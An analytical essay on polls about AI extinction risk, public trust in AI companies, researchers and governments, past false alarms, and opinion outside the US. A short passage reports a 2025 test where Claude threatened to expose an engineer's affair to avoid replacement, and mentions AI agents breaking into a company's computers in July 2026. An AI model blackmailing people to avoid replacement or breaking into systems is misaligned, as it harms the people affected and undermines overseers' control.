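In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll published the day after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, 61 percent of Americans said AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In later polls by the two, the figure was 58 percent in August 2025 and 62 percent in October 2026.

These three numbers do not form a proper trend. A civilization can collapse without everyone dying, so the 2023 question was easier to agree with than one about the future of humankind. The groups surveyed also differed. The 58 percent is a share of 4,446 adults from a random-sample panel, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, while the 62 percent is a share of registered voters. The four-point rise between them may come from leaving out people who are not registered.

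The fairer comparison is with voters in August 2025, when roughly the same share held this view, according to CNA's copy of the Reuters story. Belief among voters therefore stayed about level through a year that included the Hugging Face break-in and public resignations over the danger. The polls could have missed a small change but not a large one, since a sample of 1,000 voters, for example, has a margin of error of about three points.

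A lack of awareness does not explain this very well. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69 percent of adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People probably exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but the story had clearly reached many of them.

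In August 2025, 20 percent of adults disagreed with the statement and about 22 percent gave no opinion, so about two-fifths of the public could still have come to agree with it.

A better explanation is that the question measures only whether people think AI could endanger humanity, not how likely they think it is. Voters who thought in 2025 that the danger was conceivable, and who now think it probable, give Reuters the same answer both times. Sceptics could also see the whole July affair as a cybersecurity failure, since the agents broke into a company's computers but people stopped them and nobody died. Testing this would require asking about likelihood in the same words before and after July.

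### YouGov's repeated question

When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults at the start of April 2023 how concerned they were that AI could end the human race, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all. That total fell to 43 percent in November and, as MarketingProfs reports, to 36 percent a year later. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June, according to YouGov (2025).

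The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be explained by chance, and it happened while the warnings continued. The first poll was taken within days of the pause letter, and perhaps the alarm faded as ChatGPT became an ordinary tool. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain. Each of these smaller polls has a margin of error of three or four points, so chance could produce a rise almost that large, and the panel is opt-in.

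Liberals and conservatives have since diverged. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In October, after Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", the ABC poll found a similar gap, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

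The gap between left and right also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of people on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26 percent of the left and 17 percent of the right chose the next answer down, a "significant risk". CBS found that views of AI in general did not closely follow party or age.

The national average can hide a lot of change within political groups. Conservatives kept believing in the danger after a Republican president dismissed it, but they have not become more worried. Nearly all of the visible change since 2023 has been among liberals.

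### Do people agree with whatever a pollster suggests?

Sceptics of these polls reasonably object that most people never think about human extinction until a pollster asks, and that a question mentioning both AI and extinction suggests a link between them.

YouGov heard this complaint in April 2023 and tested it. Its first poll had asked about extinction only after asking whether AI would overtake human intelligence and quoting the pause letter's fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". About a week later, YouGov surveyed 1,000 different people without that question or quotation. It asked them first about humanity ending from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other dangers. Respondents could say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10 percent did. Concern was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions had not caused it.

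The question about aliens helps assess the objection that people will say yes to anything. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. If about that many people would report concern about any far-fetched danger, slightly more than half of the AI figure may reflect politeness or a general anxiety about whatever the pollster names. But only one person in ten was concerned about all nine dangers and 17 percent were concerned about none, so most people were concerned about some dangers and not others.

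Respondents to the August 2025 poll also did not simply agree with every statement. Agreement ranged from 67 percent for the idea that AI has uncontrollable consequences to 36 percent for the idea that it would be helpful in education.

Still, naming a specific danger raises concern about it. In YouGov's second poll, 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. More were concerned about each of three specific causes, AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, even though the general question covers all of them. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than the general one that contains it. A later YouGov survey found 41 percent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 43 percent for AI alone in June 2025.

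Some respondents also hold views that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults found that 61 percent thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". Android Central (2025) reported the same poll as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If both majorities are real, at least one respondent in ten holds both views. The two views are compatible, because a machine less intelligent than humans could still destroy humanity if it controlled missiles, but Bengio and Christiano describe a different danger.

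### Are they thinking of films?

A 1970 film showed a computer trying to take over the world, and *The Terminator* followed in 1984. Many people probably picture films like these when a pollster asks about AI and extinction. But the films don't explain well when people became concerned or which people did.

Robot films alone don't seem enough to make people fear AI. Such films had been around for decades by 2018, yet the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed that year rated AI a fairly minor global risk. Films also can't explain why concern rose by 19 points among liberals after 2023 and not at all among conservatives, since both groups presumably watch similar films.

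People who use AI or say they know a lot about it tend to be more worried that it will end humanity. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users were not simply more worried about everything. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36 percent overall. Age may explain some of this, since younger adults were much more worried about extinction and probably used the tools more.

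### An evening at Harvard

Polls record what people think but can't show whether hearing a warning changes their views. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to find out by questioning the audience before and after a talk at a Harvard University book event on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also co-authored the study, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

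Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the wording used in the AI Impacts surveys. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent.

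The audience was already alarmed before the talk. The median answer was 40 to 60 percent beforehand and 60 to 80 percent afterwards. Counting each answer as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
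|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| All (including one who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 percent. Agreement with the Statement on AI Risk, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, was already 93 percent and rose to 96 percent, while the share agreeing strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

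Chance is not a plausible explanation for the main result. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, 29 or more out of 35 would move up about once in 17,000 tries. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734, meaning the observed split is that many times more probable if the true chance of moving up is 29 in 35 than if it is one in two. Neither calculation shows why people changed their minds.

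To show that the talk persuaded people, the study needed a control group, such as a second, randomly chosen audience that heard a talk about something else and answered the same questions. Without one, we can't tell whether people were persuaded or just wanted to please the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. The 40 people who answered only the first survey are a further problem, because those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so we also don't know whether the change lasted.

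The difference between newcomers and experts is the most interesting result, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their views. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard before, and someone who has just been impressed by an argument may rate their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. The simplest explanation for the difference is that people who had already heard the case against building superintelligence heard little that was new.

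People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not representative of the public. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Statement on AI Risk. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with it, so the audience was not typical of Harvard either. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

### What happens when researchers assign the message at random

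Hoes and Gilardi avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning their messages, and reading about existential risk still made people more concerned about catastrophe. That makes it more believable that the Harvard audience changed its views because of what it heard, though the experiment didn't measure how much a live talk changes people's views or how long the change lasts.

YouGov ran a smaller test in its April 2023 poll, which asked about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. Support for a pause was 57 percent among those given no arguments. It was 61 percent among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in a letter citing "profound risks", and 60 percent among those also told that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

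With about 333 people in each group, a difference of less than seven or eight points could easily be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a modest effect from either the warning or the reply. It also measured support for a pause, not belief in the warning, and people can want a pause because they worry about jobs or fake videos. The warning also had fewer people to persuade, since a majority of those who had read no argument already wanted the pause.

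## Whom do people trust to tell the truth about AI and to control it?

People may reject a warning about AI because they distrust the person giving it, or they may believe the warning but see no point in supporting a law because they trust nobody to carry it out. For example, a voter can believe Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and still expect a federal AI agency to be useless. Pollsters have often asked about the institutions that might control AI, but very little about the people who warn about it.

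### Universities and the military came first in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) provides a baseline from June 2018. They asked 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various institutions to develop AI in the public's best interests, and in a slightly different list to manage its development and use. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49 percent had that much in the US military. For tech companies, the figures were 44 percent for developing AI and 41 percent for managing it. Only 26 percent had that much confidence in the federal government to manage it.

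Respondents had less confidence in individual companies than in "tech companies" as a group. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook. The company had just been through a scandal over its users' data, but it had already ranked last in a pilot survey a year earlier.

AI researchers and the American public trusted different institutions. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers a similar question, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), and published the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers gave the United Nations an average of 1.74, compared with 1.06 from the American public. Researchers working in the United States gave its military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Scientists such as Bengio who recommend treaties and international institutions are therefore proposing a remedy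 that their colleagues, at least in 2019, trusted more than the American public did.

### Republicans and Democrats traded places

Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. They also found that 59 percent lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Opinion changed a lot within the parties, which is not visible in the national figures. The table counts independents with the party they lean towards.

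| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Many people evidently take "the U.S. government" in a question to mean whoever is running it, so these answers are weak evidence of how much they would trust a permanent regulator. A Democrat who wants a federal AI agency now has to consider that Trump would appoint its head.

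Neither party has benefited much from the distrust. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults said in May that government policy would probably or certainly not make sure people use AI appropriately, and that Republicans were divided on the question.

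The heads of AI companies are no more widely trusted. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September, 74 percent of adults said they had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent had a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month, 73 percent were worried that AI companies had not done enough about the risks.

### Distrusting the government and wanting it to act

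People have little faith in the government, yet they want it to regulate AI. In June 2026, 80 percent of adults supported giving the federal government the power to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Forty-nine percent thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, 16 percent thought the company should, and 35 percent were not sure.

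Zhang and Dafoe cite two studies of other subjects that help explain this. One found that people who distrust others in general are more likely to support government regulation, even when they consider the government corrupt. The other found that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies.

The second explanation does not fit Pew's figures very well, since more people lacked confidence in the government than in companies. But Pew asked whether each would do its own job well, while Verasight asked who should prevail in a disagreement. Someone can doubt that the government will do its job well and still not want companies to have the final say.

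People also support regulation more when someone other than a politician does it. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favour of making AI companies meet "independent safety standards", and Verasight found 89 percent in favour of independent review before the most powerful systems are released. But the word "independent" appeals to almost everyone, and a company can also use it to describe an audit by a firm it chose and paid.

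Polls show plenty of support for AI rules but no clear agreement on who should enforce them. When Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The margin of error was three points, so the top three were practically level. Women and younger voters leaned towards the industry, while men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress. Nine months later, CBS News offered a shared role as an option, and the public preferred to have companies and government manage AI together.

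### Whom people believe about AI

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) comes closest to ranking whom people trust on AI. That October, Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States online, asking how much they trusted various people "to tell you the truth about generative AI". Seventy-one percent trusted friends and family, and 68 percent trusted "someone like me". Scientists or AI researchers came next, at 53 percent. Twenty-seven percent trusted chief executives in general, though half of employees trusted their own. Government leaders came last, at 24 percent.

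Scientists are about twice as credible as the heads of companies or governments, but barely more than half the public trusts them. The question was about telling the truth in general, and somebody who trusts "AI researchers" could be thinking of Bengio or of Yann LeCun, who hold opposite views on the risk of extinction. Edelman, a public relations firm, advised its clients to speak through peers, the most trusted group, but friends and family have to get their own information about frontier models from other sources.

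Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more directly relevant to warnings. The polling firm asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, and they most often chose university researchers and international bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* uses the same survey and reports that 69 percent named AI researchers or international bodies. The institute campaigns for regulation, but the ranking of trusted sources matches Edelman's.

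One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so worrying about AI evidently does not make people trust others who share the worry. Among people who had never used AI, it was 35 percent.

Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about what AI can do were more sceptical of companies. Those with low scores on its quiz trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. But to get full marks, respondents had to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Both claims appear in the warnings, so people who already accepted the warnings had an advantage on the quiz.

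Surveys like these can't show whether a warning works better from one person than from another. That would take an experiment in which randomly chosen groups read the same warning attributed to different people, such as a professor, a company head and a government official. Published experiments of this kind on AI warnings are hard to find. A researcher would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two messengers. YouGov's 2023 test, in which some respondents read that technology leaders wanted a pause, had about a fifth as many and did not compare messengers.

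People's stated trust in a group may also be a poor guide to whether they trust it on a particular issue. Zhang and Dafoe give the example of genetically modified food. Americans rank scientists among the people they trust most, but only 19 percent thought scientists understood the health effects of such food very well, and the public suspected them of caring more about their industry than about consumers. AI researchers could easily face the same suspicion, since many of them work or have worked for AI companies.

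### Do company heads have a reason to exaggerate?

Critics say the heads of AI companies profit from frightening people. The day after Altman's Senate testimony, Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) linked the public's fears to the industry's own story that its technology is extremely powerful and therefore valuable. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who calls the warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence. Amodei argues that careful developers should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. This is also a reason to invest in Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in February 2026.

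Another version of the charge is that the companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics on the left made versions of these accusations first, and Republicans such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took them up. Altman acknowledged in 2023 that only big companies might be able to comply with badly designed rules. Many people share the suspicion. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 percent said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent said mainly to protect the public, and a third did not know enough to say.

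But the warnings have serious drawbacks as a sales technique. Axios reports that only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll, and that several AI company heads privately feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Investors may like to hear that a product could transform the economy, but customers and voters have less reason to. Paul Keary, who runs a consulting firm, told Axios that some executives mean what they say.

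Their records partly support him, since both men wrote about AI safety before they had chatbots to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety problems in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic.

The charge that AI companies support regulation to shut out rivals fits only some of what they have done. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Altman later turned against the kind of government approval he had once requested. SB 53 also puts its strictest duties on the highest-earning developers, which makes it poorly suited to keeping out small competitors. The companies have a more obvious interest in a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and the suspicion seems better founded there.

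A company head's claim that AI is dangerous is also separate from his claim that his own company should build it. Warning of danger invites regulation that could constrain the company, and Hinton, Bengio and the UN panel, who have no frontier model to sell, say much the same. But we would expect a company head to say his company should build AI whether or not it is true. Someone can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose letting the companies write the rules.

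### The people who quit

People who resign from AI companies and warn about the technology are harder to accuse of promoting a product, because they usually give up money or influence by leaving. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, though he added that Google had behaved responsibly. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them back. A month later Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

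That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns in public without retaliation. California's SB 53 later gave some of these employees legal protection.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was more awkward for the industry's critics, because Anthropic is the company they most often accuse of exaggerating. Coxon accused AI executives of the opposite, saying they sounded calmer in public than in private. Both accusations could be true, since an executive might stress his product's power to investors and play down the chance of extinction to reporters.

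Giving up a good job is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Those who leave over safety are likely to be among the most worried employees, and thousands of their colleagues stay. They don't always leave the industry either. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about the dangers he had warned of. Former employees are most useful when they describe things that other people can check, such as a skipped test or a broken promise. Coxon's prediction for the end of the decade has to be judged on its arguments, like anyone else's. The major polls have not measured whether the public finds a former insider more believable than a professor.

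### Were GPT-2 and the 2024 elections false alarms?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a similar model. Headlines had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and the episode became a standard joke about AI warnings.

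The headlines exaggerated what OpenAI had said. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. GPT-2 turned out to be nearly harmless, so the precaution was unnecessary for that model, and researchers who wanted to study it had to wait nine months. The harms OpenAI described came with later models, which people use to fill websites with spam and write scam messages.

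Fears about the 2024 elections were more specific. Officials and researchers warned that fake audio and video could mislead voters on a huge scale, and in January thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call that used a clone of Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Federal regulators responded unusually quickly, ruling within weeks that such calls were illegal without the recipient's consent.

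As predicted, people tried to deceive voters with AI fakes, but the fakes did not overwhelm the year's major elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during those elections. Meta had an interest in saying so, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion after examining 78 political deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive voters, and the makers of the rest could have achieved much the same with cheap editing. Nobody has shown that AI fakes changed the result of a major election that year.

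Precautions may have prevented some harm, but Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that they were not the main reason the harm was limited, because no rule stopped people from using fakes made without AI. The elections are also a weak test of warnings about losing control of AI, because they involved people misusing a tool, and the outcome depended on voters and forgers rather than on how the models behaved.

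News coverage can also turn a sound test into a false alarm. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model, placed in a fictional company, had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, a column from the training company DeepLearning.AI, objects that many readers thought this had happened naturally, when skilled researchers had worked to produce it. The columnist expects the resulting hype to hurt AI for a long time. The complaint about the reporting is fair, but the test still showed what the model could do under pressure, and such behaviour is harder to dismiss as a laboratory trick after the events of July 2026.

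Sensible caution produces some false alarms. If a disaster would do 50 times as much harm as it costs to prevent, the precaution makes sense at any probability above 2 percent. A government that acts when the probability is about 2 percent will see nothing happen 49 times out of 50, and all 49 will look like mistakes to the public.

False warnings can still do damage if people stop listening. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of previous warnings had been false. It is reasonable to worry that false warnings about AI could have a similar effect, especially when they include a date.

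### Has trust fallen?

The polls show no clear drop in trust after GPT-2 or the 2024 elections. The 2018 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. In 2018, 41 percent had confidence in tech companies to manage AI, while in 2026, 24 percent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Answers to questions that pollsters have repeated changed much less. Pew's figure for companies was the same in 2024 and 2026. Edelman found that 32 percent of Americans trusted AI in October 2025, two points more than in November 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust in business was therefore rising during and just after the elections that supposedly discredited the warnings.

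Trust in technology companies was already low in 2023. In a YouGov survey that July, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen's list of polls. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes the survey as an example of slowly eroding trust in technology companies, though a single survey can't show erosion.

The quiet elections did not reassure people about deepfakes either. In August 2025, 77 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that someone could use AI to stir up political chaos, according to BusinessWorld. That figure should have been lower if the public had concluded that the 2024 warnings were false.

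Young adults are the exception. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. That change is a likelier cause of the fall in trust than an election campaign that had ended long before.

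All these figures are about companies or the technology. The polls that rate scientists are from 2018 and 2025 and used different questions, so a loss of trust in the scientists who warn about AI could have happened without showing up in any of these surveys.

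## Is public opinion different outside the United States?

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, the United States and Italy had the largest shares of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But concern seems to have jumped in many other countries too, as it did in the United States between 2022 and 2023.

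### Half of Americans, one in six South Koreans

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) is the best source on levels of concern because Pew's interviewers reached most people outside the United States by phone or in person. They questioned 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and Pew added its American panel's answers from June. The table shows 12 of the 25 countries, and its last column is what remains after adding up the three answers.

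| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
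| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

In the median country, 34 percent of adults were mainly concerned about AI and 16 percent were mainly excited. The mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned only in Israel and South Korea, and even South Koreans mostly had mixed feelings. In India, a quarter of adults gave none of these three answers, and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. India's low figure for concern partly reflects people who have no opinion yet.

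In most of the 25 countries, older people were more concerned about AI than younger ones. The gap was wide in Greece, where 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35, according to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*. The American gap was already small, and within a year young adults had become at least as worried as their elders. Young Americans therefore seem unusual, although young people elsewhere may also have changed their minds since.

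### Who answers an online survey in India?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. Each respondent answered many of the questions about one of four randomly assigned subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The trust figures therefore include attitudes to software that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

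The larger problem is that the survey was online, and half of the respondents had a university education. In India and Nigeria, 92 percent of respondents said they intentionally used AI at least every few months. Pew interviewed people face to face at about the same time and found that only 46 percent of Indians and 61 percent of Nigerians had heard or read anything about AI. The online respondents in those countries were evidently a well-connected minority. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, richer and university-educated people trust AI more, so their method probably exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries.

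The polling firm Ipsos runs a similar survey every year, also largely online. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52 percent of people across 30 countries said they were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53 percent said AI made them nervous. Respondents could agree with both statements. In the latest round, 62 percent of Britons were nervous and only 29 percent were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Across 32 countries, an average of 50 percent were nervous.

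### Worry also rose elsewhere around 2023

The average share of people nervous about AI in Ipsos's surveys rose from 39 percent in late 2021 to 52 percent in mid-2023. This 13-point rise is about as large as the American one in Pew's series, and neither level has changed much since. Ipsos changed its list of countries between the two surveys, which could explain some of the rise but probably not most of it.

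Ipsos's rounds were a year and a half apart, which is too long to date the change very precisely. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI narrows the timing a little. Between its 2022 and 2023 rounds, more of the public came to think AI would have a negative effect on society overall, and people describing their feelings often used words such as "scary" and "worry".

Gillespie and colleagues have an even better baseline, because they had put many of the same questions to people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Two years later, more people in most of those countries were worried about AI and fewer were willing to rely on it. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75 percent, and the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. American politics can't easily explain a change that appeared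 in Brazil, Britain and the United States within about two years, but ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed it reached all three countries.

By contrast, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the Ipsos data to show that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew in many countries between 2022 and 2025. But Ipsos asks about AI products and services, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about the use of AI in society. Like many Americans, people elsewhere may find AI useful for themselves and still worry about what it does to society.

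In the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 70 percent of Europeans had a positive view of robots in 2012. This fell to 64 percent in 2014 and 61 percent in 2017, by which time the question was about "robots and artificial intelligence". The new wording can't explain the fall between 2012 and 2014, so Europeans' views of robots had probably started to worsen well before ChatGPT was released. In 2024, just over 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively, but that was a different question, so the result can't show whether ChatGPT changed their minds.

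### When is it acceptable for AI to cost jobs?

Social Europe, a political magazine, published results from a survey of 24,493 people in 11 advanced economies, with fieldwork starting in 2024. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

The survey also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three conditions. Support for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without making any more profit. It was, perhaps surprisingly, lower when the job cuts raised profits, and lowest when AI also created new jobs. People apparently object most to job losses that benefit nobody.

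People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario described made at least as much difference as ideology. When it included new jobs, people across the political spectrum wanted looser rules. Support for strict regulation was among the strongest in Britain and the United States and among the weakest in Denmark and Norway. The researchers suggest that generous unemployment insurance may make people more relaxed, which is plausible but doesn't explain why South Koreans were relaxed too.

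### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose between the two. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States nine pairs of proposed regulations on AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal combined three features:

- It would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
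- Either government authorities or technology firms would write it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

In this conjoint experiment, a computer combined the proposals' features at random, so comparing respondents' choices shows how much each feature mattered. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international reach each added only about three points.

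The 12 points understate the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. If p is the share who chose safety over innovation when the aims differed, then 0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12, which makes p about 0.61. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the support for "careful" development in Fox News's poll of American voters.

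People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly leaned further towards safety. Left-right ideology made no clear difference, unlike in the 11-country survey, most likely because the subjects differ. Left and right have long disagreed about who gains and who loses when firms cut jobs, but AI safety isn't yet an established dispute between them.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. But respondents in China, Britain and the United States agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Respondents wanted governments to write the rules and preferred national rules to international ones, though Americans had no clear preference between the two. There was therefore no sign that Americans would resist the kind of international agreement Bengio wants.

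### How optimistic is Asia?

Southeast Asian countries are among the world's most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). More than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, though people can expect such a change without welcoming it. Stronger evidence that optimism differs between countries comes from the 2024 Ipsos round, in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans.

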